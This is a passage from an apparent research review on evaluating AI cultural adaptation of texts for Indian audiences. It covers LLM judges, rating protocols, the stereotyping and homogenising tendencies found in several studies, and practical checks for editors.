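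Zheng and colleagues compared their judge, Qwen3.5-Plus, with five bilingual people on 200 adapted memes. Its scores correlated best with theirs for intent (0.80, where 1 is a perfect correlation) and worst for cultural adaptation (0.69). The people also agreed with one another least about cultural adaptation. In CanMT, too, the judge did worst on this criterion. In the *Friends* study, however, localisation was among the easier criteria, perhaps because it mainly measures how Indian a text has become. Cultural adaptation depends on whether the text works for its new readers, which is harder to judge from the text alone.

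The meme judge picked the same winner as people for 89% of the memes, but its tau for the full order of four systems was 0.42. A judge that picked the winner 89% of the time and ordered the other three at random would average about 0.43, so this judge's rankings may have contained almost no information below first place. High correlations for individual scores were also easier to get because people's average ratings of the four systems ranged from 1.22 to 4.12, and telling two good adaptations apart would be much harder.

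### A metric built to find cultural errors

In *ExCAM*, Leiter, Song and colleagues (2026) trained models specifically to find cultural mistakes. Their metric takes an instruction and the text written in response, then lists each error with its location, type, severity and an explanation. It deducts one point for a minor error and five for a major one.

The training data came from nine existing tests of cultural knowledge. Some of the errors were wrong answers from those tests, such as the claim that Christmas is the most important family holiday in China. A language model invented others, and human annotators checked a sample. On a test set with equal numbers of correct and faulty texts, the better version of the metric was right about 80% of the time. In a smaller comparison, it beat GPT-5 by more than 10%.

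The metric's flags would be less reliable in an adapted series, where most scenes are presumably sound. It passed 87% of the correct texts and flagged 72% of the faulty ones. At those rates, if 50 of 1,000 scenes contained a cultural error, it would flag 36 of them and miss 14, but it would also flag about 124 sound scenes. Fewer than one flag in four would be correct. The metric could still save an editor time, since they would read about 160 scenes instead of 1,000.

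Leiter and colleagues did not test the metric on adapted text. It might flag an egg hunt at Eid, because that is a factual mistake about a custom, but it is less likely to flag a joke that no longer works. The metric did no better than chance on a dataset about irony when they left that dataset out of training. They also warn that it may favour the majority opinion in each country.

### Who should rate

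Judging content preservation requires raters who know both cultures, because they have to compare the adaptation with the original. But these raters don't represent the target audience well. They already understand the American version, so they may not notice when an adapted line would confuse someone who doesn't know it. In the *Friends* study, the raters had themselves marked the culture-specific items in the scripts.

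Ordinary readers from the target culture who haven't seen the original are better judges of whether the dialogue is natural and funny. They can't tell whether a joke has been lost, since a scene may still read well without its best joke. Professional translators are good candidates for comparing the dialogue with the original, but CanMT's results show that one translator isn't enough.

For a national audience, the readers should come from several regions. Sahoo and colleagues chose five research students from West Bengal, Chhattisgarh, Maharashtra, Delhi and Kerala, who varied more in region than in education. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.21 to 0.59 depending on the model, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

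Raters can disagree for different reasons. One may be stricter than the others. The three people who scored Zhao and colleagues' memes differed by more than a point on average for caption quality, and comparing how each of them ranked the memes would remove much of that difference. The scale may also be unclear, which researchers can fix by discussing a few examples with the raters before rating begins. Zheng and colleagues trained their raters with a written guide to common difficult cases, and agreement was good.

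Reported ratings may also contain errors. In the DIWALI study, the rater from Mumbai gave the highest average score of the five raters to five of the seven models, but the lowest to Llama-3.2-3B. That average, 1.26, is the same as the rater's average for Llama-3.2-1B in the row above. The match may be a coincidence or a copying error, so the low score is not good evidence about raters from Mumbai.

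Other disagreements reflect real differences in the audience. Diwali is a much smaller occasion in Kerala than in Delhi, so a reader from Kochi might find Maya's family visit less familiar than a reader from Delhi would. If one gives the scene a 2 for localisation and the other a 5, the average of 3.5 matches neither reader's judgement. The commissioner needs to see both scores and decide whether the text is meant for all of India.

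### A rating protocol

Neither Singh and colleagues nor Sahoo and colleagues compared the models' adaptations with a human writer's versions of the same texts, so their scores can't show whether a model is good enough to replace or assist a writer. The protocol below includes that comparison. It combines methods from the studies above with simple statistics, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. **Choose the scenes.** Draw 200 at random. If readers had no preference overall, the share of scenes in which they preferred the model's version would normally fall within 7 percentage points of 50%. With 50 scenes, the margin would be 14 points. Add every scene that contains a key joke from the brief, and report those results separately.
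2. **Commission a human adaptation.** Give the writer the same scenes, brief and limits on length as the model. Put both versions in the same layout and correct obvious typing errors, so that nothing but the writing gives either away.
3. **Recruit two groups of raters.** Five readers should come from the regions and age groups in the brief, and should not know the original. Two more people, preferably professional translators, should know both cultures. Nobody who worked on either adaptation should rate it.
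4. **Practise first.** Have everyone rate the same 20 spare scenes and discuss the differences. Then correct the instructions.
5. **Compare blind.** The five readers see both versions of each scene in random order, without being told who wrote them. They say which they would rather watch, or that they have no preference, and mark any line that confuses or offends them. The two bicultural raters also see the original, and score content preservation and each key joke.
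6. **Plant some faults.** Mix in about 20 scenes with a known mistake, such as soan papdi used as a doorstop. Raters who miss most of these are probably rushing or lack the knowledge the task needs.
7. **Keep the individual scores.** Raters can discuss disagreements afterwards, but the report should include what each of them thought beforehand.

A sample of 200 scenes is too small to detect rare problems reliably. Even if none of the sampled scenes contains an offensive line, as many as 1.5% of all scenes might. Someone from the target culture should therefore read everything before publication.

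The same reader ratings can be used to test a model judge. The judge should score each version three times, and its average score should agree with the readers' ratings about as well as the readers agree with one another on the same scenes, including those they disagreed on. It should also catch most of the planted faults. The human adaptation can't serve as the judge's reference because it is one of the two versions being compared.

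| Decision | Who or what can make it |
| --- | --- |
| Whether a line or a speaker is missing | An ordinary program |
| Which scenes an editor should read first | A model judge, even a mediocre one |
| Which of two prompts gives more natural dialogue | A model judge that has passed the test on output from both prompts |
| Whether a key joke works | Readers from the target culture, with a bicultural rater to compare the original |
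| Whether the model's version is as good as a writer's | Blind readers |
| Whether the text is ready to publish | An editor from the target culture |

A model that judges one kind of adaptation reliably may be unreliable for another. Mixtral's results for India are weak evidence of how well it would judge text adapted for a culture that appears less often in its training data, and Singh and colleagues recommend finding a model with more knowledge of that culture. Anyone who changes the judge, the target culture or the kind of text should repeat the test, though 50 new scenes may be enough to reveal a serious problem.

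## Stereotypes, missing groups and repeated plots

Harm can build up when a model makes the same choices in every scene and for every client, such as giving characters jobs in IT or leaving food from Assam out of family dinners. An editor who approves an adapted series one scene at a time can miss this harm, because each choice is unobjectionable on its own. Most of the evidence comes from studies in which models wrote new stories rather than rewrote existing texts, so not all the figures apply to adaptation.

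### Mistakes that local readers found

Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *TALES*, asked people across India to read stories that models had set in their home towns. They began with nine people in focus groups and 15 working alone, who read GPT-4 stories about subjects such as weddings and childhood. They used these readers' complaints to define seven categories of misrepresentation. The table's middle column gives examples from the new stories. The last column sorts mistakes from rewritten texts into the same categories, mostly from the *Friends* and DIWALI studies.

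| Category | In a new story | In a rewritten text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cultural inaccuracy | A wedding guest wears a mundavalya, an ornament for the bride and groom only | Children hunt for eggs at Eid |
| Unlikely scenario | The streets of Pune fill with decorations for one couple's wedding | A man spends Diwali selling CDs |
| Cliché | Every South Indian household drinks filter coffee | Paul the Wine Guy becomes Rohan the Yoga Guy |
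| Oversimplification | A Kolkata wedding has "rangoli", a general word, instead of alpana, the local floor art | Butter chicken and paneer tikka become flavours of biryani |
| Factual error | A character shops at a market in Guntur that doesn't exist | Tuesday becomes "Til-lakshadhi", apparently an invented festival |
| Linguistic inaccuracy | "Phuphaji", an uncle by marriage, refers to an aunt | "Chachi" appears in a script that was supposed to avoid Hindi |
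| Logical error | The priest at a temple is Father Thomas | Someone suggests breaking a bindi |

For the main test, 108 annotators from 71 cities, towns and villages each read five stories of about 1,000 words, set in the place they knew best. Six models from 2024 and 2025 wrote the 540 stories in English and 13 Indian languages. The annotators found at least one error in 88% of the stories and marked an average of 5.42 per story, or about one every five sentences.

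These figures overstate the cultural problem because they include bad grammar and holes in the plot. In the English stories, cultural inaccuracies were the most common kind of error, at 0.8 per story. Errors of all kinds were 56% more frequent in Hindi, Bengali, Nepali and Tamil than in English, and about four times as frequent in languages with less text online, such as Odia and Sindhi. Faulty language accounts for most of that increase. Cultural inaccuracies were less common in the languages with less text online, at 0.4 per story, probably because those stories mentioned fewer local things that the model could get wrong. Each story had only one reader, so it is unknown how often a second person from the same town would have agreed.

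Stories set in places with fewer than 100,000 people contained about one more error each than stories set in cities of over a million. The extra errors were mainly about customs and local facts, which suggests the models' training data contained less about small towns.

A story can also have few errors because it contains little local detail. Llama 3.3 70B made the fewest errors per story (3.5) but also mentioned the fewest local foods, customs and places (46). Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned almost twice as many (87) and made 3.9 errors per story. Readers rated Gemini's stories 4.1 out of 5 for relatability, compared with 3.3 for Llama's.

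The models could correctly answer questions about many of the details they had got wrong. Bhagat and colleagues turned the annotators' corrections into 1,683 questions, such as where in Manipur a certain statue stands, and put them to the same six models. On average, the models answered 77% correctly in English and 60% in Indian languages. Llama 3.3 70B correctly answered 87% of the English questions based on its own errors. Guessing must have helped, since more than two in five of the English questions were multiple choice or true-or-false. Still, CanMT found a similar gap in translation, where a model could choose the right meaning in a quiz but fail to use it when translating.

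The categories in *TALES* are useful for checking rewritten text, but the error rates probably don't apply to it. The prompts asked for market visits, local heroes and unfamiliar family traditions, so almost every sentence gave the model a chance to get something wrong. There are fewer chances in rewriting a *Friends* dialogue, which contains about three culture-specific items.

### Why clichés come so easily

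One focus-group reader said of the stories, "I would say the writer is not from India." The readers accepted that filter coffee and jasmine exist in the south, but objected to how often the stories mentioned them and to the sense that somebody was pointing them out.

*Culture is Not Trivia* explains why collections of cultural knowledge often consist of stereotypes. Researchers often build them by searching the web for statements that a certain group does a certain thing, and people make such statements only about habits they have already noticed and linked to a group. Some of these stereotypes are accurate. For example, Americans who have never been to the Midwest may know that people there call fizzy drinks "pop". Stereotypes can also persist after the facts behind them change. Pittsburgh still has a reputation for working-class plainness from its industrial past, although many of its residents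 now work in hospitals and universities.

This argument is about datasets and applies less completely to language models, which are also trained on plenty of text by Indians for other Indians. Such text mentions details like filter coffee only where they are relevant. But a prompt that asks for "Indian culture" may well steer the model away from this kind of writing and towards writing about India. If so, a prompt that describes the characters, say two nurses sharing a flat in Nagpur, should produce fewer clichés than one that names the country. None of these studies tested this on rewritten text.

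There is little evidence from rewriting. In the *Friends* study, a model judge gave the three models low average scores for stereotyping, from 1.18 to 1.62 out of 5. Singh and colleagues had given the judge a list of common stereotypes to look for, including the idea that all Indians work in call centres or IT support. Llama-3 8B turned Paul the Wine Guy into "Rohan the IT guy". A judge would be right to accept this in a single dialogue, since many men in India work in IT. It would become a stereotype if Rachel's boyfriend and Monica's next two boyfriends also worked in IT, but a judge that scores each dialogue separately can't detect that pattern.

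### Foods from four states

In the DIWALI study, Sahoo and colleagues checked which parts of India the models drew on when they rewrote American texts. They matched the replacements to the states and union territories in their dataset and mapped them under each of its 17 headings. Gemma-2-2B took its foods mainly from Uttar Pradesh, Madhya Pradesh, Maharashtra and Punjab, and none from the eight states of the Northeast. The maps for the other headings were also uneven.

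A child in Manipur or Mizoram might work through hundreds of problems in an adapted mathematics textbook and never come across a dish from home. The harm lies in the textbook as a whole, because replacing muffins with parathas doesn't make any single problem wrong, and such a problem has room for only one or two snacks.

Part of the pattern could come from the dataset, which has to list each food under a state even if people eat it everywhere. Population could also explain the results for Uttar Pradesh and Maharashtra, the two most populous states, but not for Punjab, which had about 28 million people in the 2011 census, compared with about 46 million in the Northeast. Punjabi food is famous well beyond Punjab and common in restaurants abroad, which may be why the model favoured it.

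Gemma-2-2B is a very small model from 2024, and a current one could name more northeastern dishes. That may not make its adaptations more varied, because a prompt that asks for a familiar Indian food pushes any model towards paratha every time. An adapter who wants variety has to ask for it, for instance by assigning a state to each chapter.

### The roommate's candles

Llama-3 70B changed Joey's line about a Jewish roommate's Chanukah candles into one about a Hindu roommate's diyas. Every replacement was accurate, but the adapted text no longer mentioned Jewish people.

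Jews make up about 2% of the American population, so the original shows a majority household using a minority's leftover candles and borrowing its holiday. In the Indian version, everyone belongs to the majority. Making the roommate Christian would preserve the original relationship between majority and minority, since Christians are also about 2% of India's population. Joey could then say, "Chandler's old roommate was Christian, and these are the only candles we have, so Merry Christmas, everyone."

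The usual scores wouldn't detect this. Diwali is a real festival, diyas are the right lamps for it, and nothing in the line is a cliché or an insult. The change would raise a localisation score, because Diwali is the most recognisably Indian festival the model could have chosen. Singh and colleagues also asked their annotators to think of a broad national audience, which favours whatever the majority knows best.

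This is one line by one model, and the study didn't count how many minority characters remained across the 1,110 dialogues. Such a count would be easy to make by listing every character whose religion, ethnicity or sexuality the script mentions and recording how the adaptation changed each one, if at all.

Related evidence comes from new scripts. *Fabula* (2026), a study of a story-writing tool developed with professional writers, reports that the underlying models tended to fill gaps with the dominant group. One writer deliberately gave no clues about the characters' identities and got white, middle-class people. Another described a character in gender-neutral terms, and the model still steered towards a white man in his forties. These are writers' impressions from writing sessions, but they suggest that an adapter shouldn't leave a character's background for the model to infer.

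### One story for 193 nationalities

*Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories* (Bhatt, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways to make a story local. In templated localisation, the writer puts local names and objects into a plot that stays the same for every culture. In the paper's example, Mark returns the extra change he was given at a coffee shop in Chicago after baseball practice, and Biren does the same at a tea shop in Bangalore after cricket practice. In holistic localisation, the culture also shapes the plot, setting and values. In this version, Biren is an auto-rickshaw driver in Mumbai who is tired and almost home when he notices that his last passenger has left a bag behind, and he turns round to return it.

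To find out which kind models produce, Bhatt and colleagues asked five models to write new stories on 125 topics, such as honesty and corruption, for children of 193 nationalities. Each model wrote five stories for every combination of topic and nationality, 120,625 in total. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o Mini, two Llama models and Gemma 3 12B, all released between 2023 and early 2025.

The method begins by scoring how strongly each word is associated with each nationality, using normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

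NPMI(w, c) = log [ p(w, c) / (p(w) × p(c)) ] / −log p(w, c)

Here p(w) is the probability of the word, p(c) is the probability of the nationality, and p(w, c) is the probability of finding them together. Suppose 10 of 100 stories are for Indian children, and "Diwali" appears in eight stories, all of them Indian. If we count by story, the fraction inside the logarithm is 0.08 / (0.08 × 0.10) = 10, and the NPMI is about 0.91, close to the maximum of 1. If "school" appears in 50 stories, five of them Indian, the fraction is 1 and the NPMI is 0, because the word is equally common in Indian stories and the others.

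Bhatt and colleagues then trained a classifier to guess which nationality a story was written for. On complete stories by GPT-4o Mini it was almost always right, with an F1 score of 0.968, where random guessing would score 0.005. They then masked progressively more of the words with the highest NPMI until the classifier did no better than chance. This required masking 11% of the vocabulary for GPT-4o Mini, and between 9% and 17% across the five models. Masking the same number of random words reduced the classifier's performance less.

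Finally, they measured how similar the masked stories were. Masking turns both "Mark plays baseball after school" and "Biren plays cricket after school" into "___ plays ___ after school", so stories built on a shared template should look more alike afterwards. One measure divides the number of four-word sequences that two stories share by the number of distinct four-word sequences in the pair. For stories on the same topic but for different nationalities, masking raised this measure by 26% to 67%, depending on the model. The phrase "there lived a young boy named ___" appeared in stories for all 193 nationalities, and "___ became a role model" appeared for 192.

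The results support the idea of a shared template but don't prove it. Bhatt and colleagues seem to have trained the classifier only on complete stories. A classifier that relies on names will fail when they are removed, even if the stories still differ in subtler ways it could have learned to use. Some differences did remain, because masked stories for the same nationality still resembled one another more than masked stories for different ones. The amount of shared wording was also small. For GPT-4o Mini, it rose from 1.6% to 2.1% of four-word sequences. Shared wording is also an imperfect measure of shared plot, since two stories can follow the same plot in different words.

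*Which India Survives Translation?* (Rathore, 2026) summarises a study in which Rettberg and Wigers had GPT-4o Mini write 11,800 stories for 236 nationalities. Nearly all the stories followed the same plot, in which the hero settles a minor conflict in a small community by reconnecting with tradition.

Rathore looked for the same effect within India. Claude Sonnet and Gemini wrote 54 short pieces in three traditions: the Pabuji epic of Rajasthan, classical Tamil poetry and Bengali folk tales. Rathore used software to compare them with English translations of authentic texts. Both models' pieces resembled their own tradition more than the other two, so the models distinguished between the traditions. But each model's pieces also resembled one another across traditions, with similarities of 0.52 to 0.66 on a scale where 1 means identical. Rathore takes this as a sign of partial convergence.

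Rathore also reports that pieces prompted in Hindi, Tamil or Bengali resembled the authentic texts less than pieces prompted in English. This may be an artefact of the comparison software, which was designed for English. If the models answered in the language of the prompt, their non-English pieces would have scored low regardless of content.

### Offensive markers in 19 countries

Bhatt and colleagues also compared the nationality-linked words with SeeGULL, a collection of stereotypes that language models proposed and people rated. The offensiveness ratings run from −1 (inoffensive) through 0 (neutral) to 5. The researchers found at least one stereotype for 61 countries. The average rating was neutral or inoffensive for 42 of these countries and offensive for the other 19, most of which are in Africa and West Asia. Tunisia and Syria had the highest averages in GPT-4o Mini's stories, at 3.67.

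These averages probably rest on very few words. Even in Australia, the country with the most matches, only about 2% of the linked words were on the list of stereotypes. Three people rated each stereotype, and the ten highest country averages are all multiples of one third, as they would be if each came from a single matching word. The finding is a good reason to read stories about these countries carefully, but it doesn't show that insults are common in them. The stereotypes also came from language models, as Bhatt and colleagues point out, and this may have affected how many matches they found.

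### When a repeated plot is the right choice

Bhatt and colleagues say that templated localisation may be appropriate when the aim is to preserve content while making it easier to relate to. Most work in cultural adaptation has this aim. An adapted mathematics problem has to keep its numbers. The *Friends* prompt required one new line for every old one, and giving Joey a different problem to solve would go against its instructions.

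Adapted texts do harm when publishers use them in place of local ones. If a broadcaster fills its schedule with American plots whose characters have been given Indian names, its viewers see Indian food and clothes but rarely a story that depends on how people in India live, such as one about three generations sharing a flat. Venuti's complaint about fluent translation applies here, because the better the adaptation, the harder it is to tell where the plot came from. The remedy is to commission some original stories from local writers as well, since an editor can't solve the problem by fixing scenes.

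### Writing with suggestions switched on

Homogenisation can also affect people who write their own text. In an experiment reported in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024), 60 Indians and 58 Americans wrote in English about their favourite food, festival and public figure, then wrote an email asking their boss for leave. About half of them saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed.

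The suggestions made Indian and American texts more alike, raising their average similarity from 0.48 to 0.54. Texts within each country also became more alike, but by less. To find the direction of the change, Agarwal and colleagues compared people who had suggestions with people from the other country who didn't. The suggestions moved Indians' writing towards Americans' unassisted style by 0.22 standard deviations and Americans' writing towards Indians' by 0.12, both small effects. The results are less certain than they look because the statistical tests treat thousands of pairs of texts as independent, although the texts came from only 118 people.

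The emails are the most striking part, because they don't mention any festivals or dishes. A classifier could tell Indian from American emails 82.9% of the time when they were written without suggestions. This fell to 60% with suggestions, compared with 55% for always answering "Indian".

The published examples show how cultural detail can get lost when people write with a model's suggestions. One person writing about Diwali without help described worshipping the goddess Lakshmi and honouring cows. A text written with suggestions still mentioned lamps and fireworks, but it ended with "happiness and warmth". An unaided description of biryani named the Malabar style, with nutmeg and a date chutney, while an aided one praised "rich flavors and spices". Different people wrote these texts, so the suggestions may not explain all of the differences. The model's first suggestion for a favourite festival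 was always Christmas.

This experiment didn't involve adaptation, but it matters for anyone who hires an Indian editor to repair a model's draft. If the editor's software suggests the next few words as they type, they may leave out some of what they were hired to add. The only drawback of turning the suggestions off for that job is that the editor would work somewhat more slowly.

### The case for adapting anyway

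One argument for adaptation is that an imperfect local version is better than none. Many Indian children would otherwise get the problem about fruit roll-ups unchanged, and small publishers can't afford a writer for every region. In the experiment with suggestions, Indians finished their texts 35% faster, which is some evidence of practical benefit. There is also demand, since Bhagat and colleagues cite figures showing that half of India's internet users prefer Indian languages online. But *TALES* found the most errors in those languages, so the people who would benefit most from adaptation would often get the least accurate text.

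Human localisers stereotype too. The translators of the *belles infidèles* reshaped ancient authors to suit French manners. The sample adaptation in the *Friends* prompt, presumably written by a person, replaced a vegan cafe with a chai stall near a temple. These are only examples, and there is no good measurement of how often professional localisers stereotype. *TALES* and the study of 193 nationalities don't include human-written stories for comparison, so they can't show that models do worse than people at the same task. Children's stories about honesty, for example, may be formulaic whoever writes them.

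Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, compared models with people, though on interpreting stories rather than adapting them. They collected the morals that people drew from stories in 14 language-culture pairs, then asked models including GPT-4o and Gemini for morals too. Human evaluators preferred the models' answers, but those answers varied much less between languages and drew on a narrower set of values. This suggests that ten publishers using the same model may all get the same clichés, whereas ten human localisers would each bring their own. Preference tests won't reveal this loss of variety, since readers can like each version on its own.

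*Culture is Not Trivia* recommends that developers name the audience and the use when they localise, because these determine how much adaptation is helpful. A recipe app can usefully suggest local ingredients. A health chatbot that infers what a patient eats from their nationality may insult them, and differences in medical knowledge may matter more to its users than differences in nationality.

### Checks for an editor

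These checks need a spreadsheet and somebody who knows the target culture. Most of them work only on a whole series or book.

| What the editor does | What it could find |
| --- | --- |
| List every character's name, job, religion and region | Three boyfriends called Rohan, all in IT |
| Mark each minority character in the original and record what they have become | A Jewish roommate who is now Hindu |
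| Write the home state beside each food, festival and place | Two hundred problems with nothing from the Northeast |
| Ask whether a local person would bother to mention each detail | A sentence explaining that South Indians drink filter coffee |
| Cover the names, foods and festivals, and read what is left | A plot that could happen anywhere |
| Turn each custom into a plain question and put it to a model in a new conversation | A wedding guest wearing the bride's ornament |

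The results need to be judged against the brief. A plot that could happen anywhere is fine if the client asked for an adapted sitcom, but not if they asked for a story about life in Assam. The right mix of states also depends on the brief and doesn't need to match the census. A series set in Pune will naturally have a lot of Maharashtrian food, while a national textbook should draw its examples from more states.

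Asking a model questions is worth trying because the models in *TALES* could often correctly answer questions about facts they had got wrong in their writing. The questions should be neutral, such as "Who wears a mundavalya at a wedding?", since a model may simply confirm what a leading question suggests. Such questions won't catch clichés, which are usually true.

For those, the editor needs a reader from the place where the story is set. One of the experts interviewed for *Fabula* said that evaluation should be done by "someone from the culture itself", and a reader from Delhi doesn't really qualify for a story set in a small town in Odisha. The cost is modest. Bhagat and colleagues paid annotators 1,000 rupees for two hours' work, in which each checked five stories.
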